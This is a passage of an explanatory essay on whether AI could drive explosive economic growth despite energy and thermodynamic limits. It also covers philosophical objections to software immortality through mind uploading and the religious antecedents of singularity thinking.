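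The reply based on prices works best for things that people buy and sell. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so a factory that emits carbon dioxide pays nothing unless a government makes it pay. Herrington points out that taxes do not fully reflect the cost of pollution anywhere, and cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies amount to 6.5% of world output. Most of that sum is environmental damage that polluters don't pay for, not cash from governments. Randers conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the 1972 book assumed, and he expected pollution to stop growth instead.

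Solow also said that the economic reply depends on how easily other inputs can replace natural resources. If the replacement is easy, he said in a 1974 lecture, the world "can, in effect, get along without natural resources". But if there is a limit to how much output a unit of resources can produce, he said, catastrophe is unavoidable once they run out. An elasticity of substitution of one again separates the two cases.

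### Entropy and the steady state

The Romanian-born economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) that the second law of thermodynamics sets a ceiling on growth. Burning coal turns concentrated energy into scattered heat that can no longer do the same work, even though the total amount of energy stays the same. Entropy is a measure of this scattering. An economy takes in concentrated resources and gives out waste, so in his view it permanently uses up the resources it depends on. He extended the argument to materials, because rust and tyre wear spread particles too thinly for anyone to gather them again.

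But the second law applies to the Earth together with its surroundings, and the Earth keeps receiving sunlight. With enough energy, people could in principle collect even widely scattered materials, as the physicist Robert Ayres argued in reply. Entropy therefore limits how much an economy can do each year, but that limit depends on the energy supply and could be far above present use.

In *Steady-State Economics* (1977), Herman Daly, a student of Georgescu-Roegen, proposed keeping the population and the stock of goods constant while using as little energy and material as possible. People would use renewable resources no faster than they grow back and produce waste no faster than nature can absorb it. Knowledge and the quality of goods could still improve, which Daly called development rather than growth. He also disputed that machines can easily replace resources, arguing that more fishing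 boats do not bring in a bigger catch when there are too few fish.

Georgescu-Roegen objected that even a steady state would eventually exhaust its minerals. Neither man's argument gives a date for the end of growth.

### From 20 terawatts to all the sunlight

The physicist Tom Murphy, who writes the blog Do the Math, calculated dates from energy use. American energy use has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. He lowered the rate to 2.3%, because energy use then rises almost exactly tenfold every century. The time until energy use reaches a limit is

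$$t = \frac{\ln(E_{\max}/E_0)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

where $E_0$ is present use, $E_{\max}$ is the limit and $g$ is annual growth. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, some 6,100 times as much. At 2.3% growth, energy use reaches that level in about 380 years. Murphy started from 12 terawatts and got 400. At 30% growth, it takes 33 years. Erdil and Besiroglu's rougher estimate of a thousandfold rise (section 2) shortens that by only seven years.

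Sources such as nuclear fusion would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. If human activity adds a fraction $f$ to the heat from sunlight, a surface at 288 kelvins (15°C) warms to about $288(1+f)^{1/4}$.

| Heat from energy use, compared with absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present use | Warming | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
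|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61 | 0.7°C | 181 | 16 |
| 10% | 610 | 7°C | 282 | 24 |
| 100% | 6,100 | 54°C | 383 | 33 |

These temperatures leave out feedbacks such as melting ice, which would add to the warming. Fusion power would therefore have to stay well below the total sunlight to keep the warming tolerable. Solar power adds much less heat, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but it needs space. Murphy calculates that covering all the world's land with 20%-efficient panels would supply about 7,000 terawatts, or 350 times present use.

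If energy use has to rise in step with output, growth cannot continue at 2.3% a year for a thousand years, and output can never become infinite. Noahpinion (2012), an economics blog that discussed Murphy's argument, accepted that growth must eventually stop. But on the table's figures, energy limits would not prevent explosive growth from starting, though such growth would reach them within a lifetime. An economy that grew by 30% a year until its waste heat reached 1% of sunlight would become 61 times as large in 16 years, which is far beyond Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity.

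### Can output grow without more energy?

Output can grow faster than resource use, which is called decoupling. Decoupling is relative if energy or material use still grows, but more slowly than output, and absolute if it stays level or falls while output grows. Only absolute decoupling allows growth to continue once energy use has reached its limit.

In 2020, Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies of decoupling and found that relative decoupling of materials and carbon emissions from output is common, but lasting absolute decoupling is rare. Some industrial countries had recently reduced their emissions while their economies grew, but the reductions were smaller when emissions from imported goods were included. They found little decoupling, even relative, for the energy left to do work or provide heat after losses in engines and power stations. In the same year, Tere Vadén and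 colleagues reviewed 179 articles and found no evidence that any whole economy had achieved absolute decoupling from resource use.

The finding about useful energy matters because conversion losses can fall only so far. In Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), Murphy estimates that society could become about twice as energy-efficient. Two thirds of American energy goes through heat engines, and an engine running between 1,500 kelvins and room temperature cannot be more than 80% efficient. If efficiency improves by 1% a year, it doubles in 70 years. That rate of improvement would delay the date in the 30% growth case by little more than a year. To keep energy use constant in that case, energy per unit of output would have to fall by 23% every year.

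Murphy then argues that for output to keep growing by 5% a year with constant energy use, activities that need hardly any energy would have to make up 98% of the economy by the end of the century. He finds this preposterous, since food and energy would become almost free and farmers would be far poorer than everyone else. But farming already makes up only about 1% of American output, and farmers did not become destitute as its share fell, because each now produces much more. Murphy admits that this part of his argument follows less directly from physics.

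Energy might instead become expensive, which would be a more serious obstacle. Suppose energy accounts for 8% of costs and its supply is fixed, while everything else becomes unlimited. The formula from section 6 then gives a ceiling on output of

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.08}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

times its present level. That is about three times at an elasticity of 0.3, 12.5 times at 0.5 and nearly 2,000 times at 0.75. Increasing the energy supply would raise the ceiling in proportion. The critics are right that there is a ceiling if the elasticity is below one, but a small change in the elasticity decides whether it is near or distant.

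### How much energy a computation needs

Nordhaus replies to the physical objection with the example of computing. ENIAC, an early American computer, used about 150 kilowatts, or about 55 watts for each operation per second. He calculates that a desktop computer in 2015 used about 75 watts for 10 trillion operations per second. The energy needed for one operation had therefore fallen by a factor of almost 10 trillion. Nordhaus concludes that, at least in theory, using less material and making devices smaller can overcome physical limits on accelerating growth.

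Most of that improvement cannot happen again with the same kind of chip. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Practical transistors need at least 10 to 100 times as much energy to store a bit reliably, and chips also lose energy in their wires. Allowing for these losses, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then, though this figure is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten either way. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold improvement would take about 20 years.

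Reversible computing could in principle go further, because it avoids erasing information. But aleph.se's *Energy requirements of the singularity* points out that a computer still has to erase errors and prepare new memory, and both release heat. The post also finds that, if past trends continue, in about 300 years people would need all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Centauri Dreams describes a calculation by Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams in which growth in computing would require that much energy in about a century. Both dates depend on the assumed trends, and neither is a forecast.

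More efficient chips have also not reduced the total energy that AI uses. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues calculate in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that the computation used to train leading AI models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubled only every 22.7 months. If both trends continue, the energy needed to train a leading model will more than triple each year.

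Nordhaus's example is also unusually favourable because information weighs almost nothing. By contrast, heating water for a shower takes a fixed amount of energy unless people use less water or let less heat escape. technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) calls the hope that AI's discoveries will free its own growth from energy limits an "AI perpetual motion machine". That is a fair objection to endless growth, but it does not apply to the more modest claim that AI could help people find enough energy for several decades of very fast growth.

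### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill and colleagues accept that AI might cause explosive growth and argue that this would be dangerous. They belong to the post-growth school, whose members want rich countries to pursue well-being within environmental limits instead of higher output. Daly's steady-state economics is part of this school. O'Neill and his colleagues argue that "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean making AI systems act as people intend, will not be enough if the economy that builds the systems is directed towards the wrong goals.

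The paper, first released in February 2026, turns other authors' forecasts into five scenarios for world output per person. The modest growth scenario is based on Acemoglu's estimate, and the intelligence explosion scenario is based on an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The last column below is calculated from the growth rates.

| Scenario | Annual growth of output per person | Output per person in 2050 (2025 = 1) |
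|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 15% in 2027, 30% from 2028 | about 490 |
| Baseline AGI (AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work) | Rises steadily to 18% by 2045 | about 15 |
| Widespread adoption | 2.74% to 2035, then 2.07% | 1.8 |
| Modest growth | 2.19% | 1.7 |
| Human extinction | Follows baseline AGI to 2030, then collapses | 0 |

The paper gives no numerical estimate of the energy or materials these economies would use. It argues that the rebound effect could make the damage catastrophic. When a factory becomes more efficient, its products get cheaper, so people buy more of them, which cancels some or all of the savings. For AI itself, the paper describes a hypothetical scenario in which precision farming reduces land conversion and nutrient pollution, while data centres use more water and worsen climate change.

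On a rough calculation that assumes a constant population and a 1% annual fall in energy per unit of output, energy use in 2050 would be about 380 times today's in the intelligence explosion scenario and 12 times today's in the baseline AGI scenario. Without solar power, waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about 4°C in the first case but only 0.1°C in the second. A twelvefold rise could still do great damage through mining, land use and carbon emissions. The environmental objection to explosive growth is therefore much stronger than the claim that such growth is physically impossible.

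O'Neill and his colleagues propose legal caps on energy and material use, including limits on the electricity and computing power of data centres. A cap deals with the rebound effect directly, because savings in one place cannot raise total use above the limit. They also suggest taxes on environmental damage, guaranteed jobs, and turning the main AI companies into collectively owned non-profits. They argue that AI should serve as a tool for particular problems and not act on its own. It should aim for "satisficing", or meeting several minimum needs at once without maximising any single quantity.

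They do not test these proposals in an economic model, though they name some that could be used. Their claim that building AI in a growth economy would train it to pursue growth is also weak, because developers train AI systems to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise a country's output. Competition for revenue may still make companies careless about safety, as they argue, but this can also happen in an economy that isn't growing.

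### Power shortages now and limits later

Data centres already face electricity shortages that have little to do with how much sunlight reaches the Earth. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and forecast that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. The 2024 figure is an average of 0.047 terawatts, roughly 0.25% of all the energy people use.

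The agency warned that waits for grid connections and equipment could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. A new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically waited almost five years between requesting a grid connection and starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008.

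Delays this long matter a great deal for explosive growth, because an economy growing by 30% a year would almost quadruple in five years, before a power station requested at the start had produced any electricity. These shortages are good evidence against a sudden jump in growth over the next few years, but they are poor evidence about growth over the next fifty because queues, permits and factory capacity can change. Companies can also put gas turbines next to their data centres instead of waiting for the grid.

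The energy needed to build new power stations is a more lasting limit on speed. Murphy puts the energy return of solar power at ten to one. At that ratio, a panel that lasts 25 years takes two and a half years to produce the energy used to make it. If solar capacity grew by 30% a year, about two thirds of its output would go into making more panels. The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany puts the payback time of newer systems in Europe at about one year, which would reduce that share to roughly a quarter. Solar power could therefore grow by 30% a year and still leave most of its energy for other uses, if factories, materials and installation crews kept up.

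## What is technological supernaturalism, and does software immortality make sense?

Technological supernaturalism is the hope of immortality as software, which goes well beyond expecting fast growth. Diane Proudfoot argues in *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012), a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, that the belief closely resembles religion and lacks an adequate account of how a person could survive as software.

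### Four versions of the belief

Proudfoot's main targets are Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The basic plan is to upload a mind using a detailed scan of the brain. Kurzweil expects software people to live on the internet and to project a virtual or physical body whenever they want one. Moravec imagines sending a mind to a robot near a distant star and beaming it home with its new memories.

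Moravec and Tipler also expect machines to revive the dead by piecing together information about past people and then simulating their minds, bodies and surroundings.

| | Who could live on | Would it be the same person? | What the new life would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | People with scanned brains | A person is a pattern, but a copy made in his lifetime would not be him | Truly meaningful and never boring |
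| Moravec | The same people and the long dead | Yes, until copies grow apart | Far greater abilities, but also software parasites |
| Tipler | Everyone who has ever lived | Yes, if the patterns are close enough | Much like the heaven of the great religions |
| Bostrom | People with scanned brains | Perhaps not | "Surpassing bliss" |

### The likeness to religion

The twelfth-century rabbi Moses Maimonides taught that the body only carries the soul, and that the world to come consists of souls without bodies. In technological supernaturalism, a program replaces the soul, and machines replace the God who raises the dead. Tipler considers St Paul's claim that the dead would have a "spiritual body" completely accurate, because a simulated body would never die. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through the universe until it wakes up, which he says is about as close to God as he can imagine.

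The two kinds of afterlife are also vague in the same way. Maimonides said that no living person could understand the bliss of the religious afterlife, and Bostrom says the same about the feelings of posthumans, the software successors of people. Proudfoot objects that a promise nobody can understand has little content. She also doubts that greater intelligence would guarantee happiness, since it might equally bring deeper despair.

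In *The Machine in the Ghost*, Burdett and Leung (2023) see a similar pattern in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology. They argue that its followers reject the supernatural but treat the world of information as a supernatural realm, set against nature. Thinking of people as information does not have to lead to this view. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls a person "a packet of information" but dismisses transhumanism as full of "fanciful and fictional claims".

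These similarities do not show that either belief is false. To make that case, Proudfoot asks whether the person in the computer would be the same person who died.

### One person, two copies

Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler all hold versions of what Kurzweil calls patternism, the view that a person is a pattern, which different materials can carry. Moravec calls the rest "mere jelly". All three argue that the body replaces its atoms over the years, so only the pattern lasts. Proudfoot replies that a body can remain the same body while its atoms change. She also objects that patternists never settle whether the pattern that matters is the arrangement of atoms, the network of neurons, or a person's memories and character.

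Her main objection is the duplication problem, which the philosopher Bernard Williams stated in its classic form. Suppose a company scans Anna's brain and, after her death, runs two copies of the file, copy B on the internet and copy C in a robot near another star.

1. According to patternism, an upload is Anna if it has her pattern.
2. B has Anna's pattern, so B is Anna.
3. C has Anna's pattern, so C is Anna.
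4. If B is Anna and C is Anna, then B is C.
5. But B and C are in different places and have different experiences, so B is not C.

The fourth and fifth steps contradict each other, so an earlier step must be rejected. Step 4 is a basic rule of identity, called transitivity, so the obvious claim to reject is patternism itself. Both copies come from the same file, so Anna's relatives would have no grounds for insisting that only B is Anna. If C is not Anna, then neither is B, and Anna is dead.

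Promising to run only one copy at a time doesn't help. Moravec wants many scattered copies as protection against accidents, and Proudfoot considers the promise a practical answer to a logical problem. Whether B is Anna should hardly depend on whether someone has switched on another computer. Some philosophers accept that it does. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes closest-continuer theories, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. But B and C are equally close to Anna, so these theories give no reason to pick one over the other.

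Moravec rejects step 5 and sees no problem in one person having two bodies. But he also says that copies become different people as their experiences diverge. That brings back the contradiction, because if B and C are the same person at first, and each is still that person a year later, then B and C are still the same person as each other.

### Ways out of the contradiction

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that survival does not require identity. If surgeons put the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies and both halves kept working, the man could not be identical to both of the resulting people. Parfit says the man would still survive as both, and that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. Anna could survive as B and C in the same sense.

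This removes the contradiction, but Proudfoot points out that whatever survives my death is then not me. How much that matters depends on why someone wants to survive. A scientist who wants her research finished loses little if a copy finishes it, but if she wants to see the results herself, the copy doesn't give her what she wanted.

The divided brain also raises the problem of duplication without software, and Proudfoot notes that even theories of identity that require the same body face a version of it. Walker (2011) argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading raises no harder questions about identity than moving a person into another body. But human brains do not divide in ordinary life, whereas easy copying is one of the main attractions of being software.

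Another possible solution is to let statements of identity be partly true. In fuzzy logic, "B is Anna" and "C is Anna" can both be half true while "B is C" is completely false. This would also help with upgrades. If Anna is exactly one pattern, any change to it ends her. Tipler asks only that the old and new patterns be "sufficiently close". Suppose that means 90% the same, and each upgrade preserves 95% of the current pattern. Anna survives each upgrade, so by transitivity she survives all of them. After three upgrades, however, only 86% of the original pattern is left, so by Tipler's test she has not survived. With fuzzy identity, it becomes less true with each upgrade that she is the same person.

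Proudfoot takes this idea seriously but finds two problems. First, its defenders still have to explain what it means for it to be half true that someone is Anna. Second, the philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1978 that vague identity leads to a contradiction. If it is indeterminate whether B is Anna, then B has the property of being indeterminately identical to Anna. Anna lacks that property, because she is definitely herself. Things with different properties cannot be identical, so B is not Anna. Even if Evans is wrong, survival that is only half true is much less than believers promise.

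A patternist could instead define survival as an unbroken chain of small changes, which is roughly how many philosophers explain why an adult is the same person as a child. That solves the problem of upgrades, but two chains can start from Anna, so the duplication problem remains.

Proudfoot also rejects the reply that one upload is Anna and the others are mere back-ups, arguing that a mere copy is still a mere copy when it is the only one. Kurzweil nearly concedes this when he says that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, even if he died and the copy remained. That contradicts patternism, but he still holds patternism "despite these dilemmas".

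### Can one person branch into two?

Some defenders of uploading accept that one person can become two. Mark Walker's *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* relies on the distinction between types and tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. If a person is also a type, B and C are two tokens of the same person, just as two copies of *Emma* are tokens of the same novel. This answers step 5, because two tokens can be in different places and still be the same person. It also helps with some legal questions. If Anna had committed a murder before her scan, it would be odd to let both copies go free because neither was identical to her.

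Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You* argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, as a novel is. He points out that the leading theories of personal identity treat a person as a particular thing. I think most people who fear death would agree with those theories, since a novel feels nothing, and if someone tortures one copy of a person, another copy feels no pain.

Other philosophers would reject uploading even if nobody ever made a second copy. Eric Olson explains that the hope of surviving by uploading depends on the common assumption that a person continues to exist through psychological continuity, meaning that later mental states resemble and come from earlier ones. Olson himself argued in 1997 that people are animals and continue to exist as animals do. A program is not an animal, so on that view Anna dies with her body.

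*Killed by Bad Philosophy*, a defence of brain preservation, imagines people in 2110 lamenting that their grandparents refused uploading because they could not accept that they were physical machines. But someone can believe they are a physical machine and still refuse. Chalmers gives the example of a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone kills Chalmers, he is dead even though the twin survives.

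### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers makes a better case for uploading by imagining it done gradually. Tiny devices learn to imitate the neurons of a man called Dave, and replace 1% of his brain each month. The new parts do exactly what the old ones did, so it is hard to believe that any one month's replacement kills him. If Dave is the same person after each step, then by transitivity the software Dave after 100 months is the original Dave. Chalmers then imagines the process taking hours, minutes or seconds, and asks why replacing everything at once should be any different.

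Proudfoot and Chalmers both rely on the transitivity of identity. Proudfoot uses it to argue that two copies cannot both be Anna, and Chalmers uses it to argue that Dave survives 100 replacements. Both arguments are therefore weaker if identity is fuzzy. Dave, for example, might become slightly less himself every month.

Dave would also have to remain conscious. Proudfoot raises the possibility of a machine that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Chalmers considers it very unlikely that consciousness would vanish when a device replaced one last neuron, or fade while Dave kept insisting that nothing had changed. His argument makes the loss of consciousness seem strange but cannot rule it out.

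Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading. He would hesitate before an instant upload that destroyed his brain, because the gradual steps may be what preserves identity. Other philosophers are divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter. About 38% leaned towards calling this survival, and 31% towards calling it death. Among those who favoured a psychological theory of identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological one.

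Even if gradual replacement works, it does not provide the immortality Moravec describes. Once Dave is software, people can copy him, and the duplication problem returns. If only the running program is Dave, his back-ups cannot save him when the computer fails. He might live a very long time, but he could still die in an accident.

### Why would machines revive anyone?

Reviving the dead also requires machines that want to do it. Moravec thinks they will be so powerful that a brief interest in the human past would be enough for them to replay all of it. Tipler expects them to feel obliged to their makers, or to need complete knowledge for their own survival. Proudfoot replies that both men are crediting machines with human motives. The machines might feel no more obligation to people than people feel to millipedes, and if they needed complete knowledge, they would also have to simulate the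 worst human lives. Moravec himself predicts that people who become software will turn into "very unhuman disembodied superminds", which makes their wishes even harder to guess.

The evidence needed to reconstruct people might also be missing. Proudfoot argues that whatever traces survive will fit many different human pasts, so the machines could not tell which one was real. Chalmers is more hopeful about people who leave behind brain scans, videos and writings, from which a superintelligence might build something close to the original mind. But he too doubts that our successors will want to revive everyone.

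These objections are strongest against the hope of reviving the long dead. Someone who pays a company to scan their brain depends on the company keeping its contract, not on machines being grateful. People might also build machines designed to revive the dead, but the missing information would still be a problem.

### Does fear of death explain the belief?

Proudfoot suggests that belief in the singularity may be a way of coping with the fear of death. She draws on terror management theory, which holds that people want to stay alive but know they will die. According to the theory, this conflict could cause paralysing fear, which people control by believing in immortality and powerful protectors. She thinks software immortality works no better as a remedy than traditional religion, because it also depends on faith.

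Replication Index's *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022) explains that experimenters ask some participants to think about their own death and others to think about something else unpleasant, such as a visit to the dentist. The theory predicts that reminders of death make people defend their own culture's beliefs more strongly. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviews at least 643 studies from this very large literature.

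Several replications have failed to support this prediction. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories repeated a classic 1994 experiment with 2,220 participants and could not reproduce its result under any conditions, with or without help from the original authors. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) reanalysed the data and also reported evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports further failures with 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States.

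The older studies may still contain a small real effect. *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature* (Benjamin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether selective publication alone could explain the published results. It found some genuine evidence, but for a much smaller effect than psychologists had believed. *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues) combined 64 results on whether the effect of death reminders depends on which social norm people have in mind. It found a small-to-medium effect of 0.34 standard deviations, along with signs of publication bias or flexible analysis.

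One part of the theory did replicate. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 11 countries and found that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind, especially when there is no delay before the test. This does not show that people then cling to their beliefs, which is a much stronger claim.

None of these experiments was about the singularity. According to Jong, Ross and colleagues in *The religious correlates of death anxiety*, the theory predicts that very religious and firmly irreligious people fear death least, and uncertain people fear it most. If hopes of uploading work the same way, convinced believers should fear death less than people who half believe. Proudfoot gives no data on this, so her psychological explanation has much weaker support than her argument about identity.

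### Heylighen's reply

In his published commentary on Proudfoot's chapter, Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, agrees with her about the religious parallel and thinks the technological belief comes directly from the religious one. But he dismisses her argument about identity as "analytic nitpicking". He argues that personal identity is vague and keeps changing, so a rule like transitivity probably does not apply to it. He doesn't think fuzzy logic solves this, because it still works with fixed distinctions.

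Heylighen's own test is continuity. His atoms, knowledge and personality have all changed since childhood, but the rough outline of his body and personality has persisted without a break. If a machine recreated his personality decades after his death, that continuity would be broken, and the new mind would have neither his body nor his surroundings. He therefore rejects resurrection by machines. Like Chalmers, though, he accepts that people might live on by gradually replacing their parts with electronics, as long as they could still sense the world and act in it.

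Heylighen is right that everyday identity is not sharply defined, but someone deciding whether to let a machine destroy their brain wants to know if they will wake up, and calling identity fluid does not answer that question. His test also faces the duplication problem if a continuous process splits in two, as in Parfit's example of the divided brain.

Chalmers has some sympathy for the more radical view that there is no deep fact about who survives. On this view, uploading is as good as ordinary survival if people come to care about their uploads as they now care about their future selves.

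### Singularities without immortality

Proudfoot does not claim to have refuted the singularity. She says in a footnote that being useful as a treatment for death anxiety does not falsify the hypothesis, any more than it falsifies religion. Her argument about identity does not falsify it either. She argues that even if Kurzweil's forecasts for computing and brain science are broadly right, they cannot by themselves show that people will become immortal software. Kurzweil is confident that human-level AI will arrive by the end of the 2020s, but she notes that many AI researchers consider that goal ill-defined or unproductive.

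Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's singularity, Nordhaus's economic singularity and the models of explosive growth do not depend on anyone surviving as software. Chalmers's 2010 paper *The Singularity* treats the arrival of an intelligence explosion and survival by uploading as separate questions. Kurzweil combines them, but the duplication problem affects only his promise of survival, not his forecast for machines.

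Uploads could cause an economic singularity even if no one survives being uploaded. Bostrom notes that copying an upload would take very little time, so the supply of highly skilled workers could grow exponentially. These workers would produce just as much if each were only a copy of the original person.

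## Where do the religious themes in singularity thought come from?

Some of the religious themes come directly from religious writers. Frank Tipler, for example, openly took his picture of the end of the universe from a Jesuit priest. Other similarities are harder to explain. Singularity thinkers may have inherited their hopes from religion, or they may have arrived at them independently, since people in every age have wanted to escape death.

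### Influence or likeness?

The idea that science should raise the dead is older than the computer. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian librarian and Orthodox Christian philosopher, taught that humanity had a duty, which he called "the common task", to bring all its ancestors back to life. In *The Desire to Upload*, a theological study of transhumanism, Villegas (2023) writes that Fedorov's modern followers, known as cosmists, still have this aim. Moravec and Tipler expect computers to do something very similar, but the resemblance is not evidence that they got the idea from Fedorov.

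Tipler's ideas are clearly linked to those of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard thought that evolution leads from matter to life to mind, and that all minds will finally unite with God at what he called the Omega Point. In 1986 Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow identified the final singularity of physics, the end state of the universe, with Teilhard's Omega Point. Tipler later based his theory of resurrection by computer on this idea.

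Kurzweil's debt to Teilhard is less certain. He divides history into six epochs: matter, life, brains, technology, the merger of human and machine intelligence, and a universe full of intelligence. The first three and the last match Teilhard's scheme, although Kurzweil gives no source for them. The first three are weak evidence of influence, because matter, life and mind did appear in that order and any history of the universe would list them that way. The shared ending, in which the cosmos becomes a single thinking whole, is better evidence. Any influence may have come through Tipler or the New Age writers who had already popularised Teilhard.

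The biologist Julian Huxley was a friend of Teilhard and wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book. In *Religion Without Revelation* (1927), Huxley argued that religious feeling could survive without a personal God. In a 1957 essay he proposed the word "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity can transcend itself. Decades later, transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes listed him among their forerunners. But the movement began mainly in California in the 1960s, among people interested in freezing the dead and in psychedelic drugs, and there is little direct evidence that they were following Huxley.

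Some transhumanists knew Teilhard's ideas and rejected them. Max More, a philosopher who led the movement's Extropian branch from the late 1980s, wants progress that never ends. Villegas explains that More objects to Teilhard's Omega Point because it gives evolution a final goal.

The proven borrowings therefore concern the end of the universe and the raising of the dead. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs neither.

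### A much older source?

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that the religious element goes back a thousand years. He studied what inventors and scientists wrote about their aims, from medieval monks to the builders of spacecraft and AI. In his account, Christian thinkers in the early Middle Ages began to see the practical arts as a way to regain the perfection that Adam had lost, and engineers have worked in that spirit ever since. His case is strong for people who described their motives in religious terms, such as Francis Bacon, who hoped that science would restore the power over nature that humanity had lost at the Fall.

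The case is weaker for AI, because several of its leading figures were hostile to religion. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, dismissed belief in gods as superstition. In *Transhumanism*, Sherbert (2024) responds to this difficulty by following the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that a secularised idea remains a religious one. Sherbert calls transhumanism a "religion without religion", arguing that it has no God but keeps such features as faith in a predetermined saving event. Almost nothing could count against this approach, because if secularised ideas are still religious, even Minsky's atheism is no evidence that his hopes had another source.

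A similar argument about progress began long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is the Christian story of salvation in a secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1966 that the modern idea had developed independently. Both treated religious and secular hopes as clearly separate, but many people in eighteenth-century Britain held the two together. Joseph Priestley, a clergyman and chemist, saw scientific progress as part of God's plan. In the United States, Christians who expected a thousand-year age of peace took rapid invention as a sign that it was coming. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an article from CDAMM, a centre that studies apocalyptic movements, the belief that technology will bring salvation is still particularly prominent in the United States. An American engineer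 could absorb that hope from the surrounding culture without reading a theologian. Such influence is plausible, but much harder to document than Tipler's use of Teilhard.

### Geraci's four marks of apocalyptic thought

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison. He compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, including 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) named three common elements: alienation from the present world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in it. His fuller account adds a fourth, dualism, which is a division of the world into two opposed sides.

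| Mark | Ancient texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good against evil | Valuable minds against bodies that hold them back |
| Alienation | Good people suffer while evil has the upper hand | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| New world | God will soon establish a kingdom without evil | Evolution will soon produce a virtual world of superintelligent minds |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Robot bodies, and later virtual ones |

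Two of these marks, alienation and hope for a new world, are too general to prove much, because they also fit most revolutionary politics. The promise of new bodies is far more specific. Dualism fits less neatly than the table suggests, because the ancient writers opposed good to evil, whereas Moravec opposes mind to body. Judgment, an important element of the ancient texts, is missing. In the Book of Revelation, God judges the dead by what they have done, but Kurzweil offers immortality to everyone alive at the time, and Tipler extends it to everyone who has ever lived.

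Similarities between texts cannot show that one tradition caused the other. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) supports the causal claim by comparing the West with Japan. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed a ceremony, and workers brought the machines flowers. In Shinto, sacred power can be present in objects, including man-made ones. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. In Japan, robots can have religious meaning without offering people an escape from their bodies.

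The comparison suggests that robots do not inspire the same religious hopes everywhere. But it relies on examples rather than a survey of Japanese and American engineers' beliefs. Japanese writers have also imagined minds that leave their bodies, as in the comic *The Ghost in the Shell* (1989). Geraci calls for much more research on Japan and says that almost nothing is known about the influence of other religions, such as those of India.

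### From books to laboratories

Geraci also asked how far these ideas had spread among people who build robots. He visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Many of the older staff had read Moravec's *Mind Children*, while quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Of the hobbyists who answered a survey he publicised on robotics websites, 30% had read at least one book like *Mind Children*. People who answer such a survey may be unusually interested in the subject, and those who read Kurzweil don't necessarily believe him.

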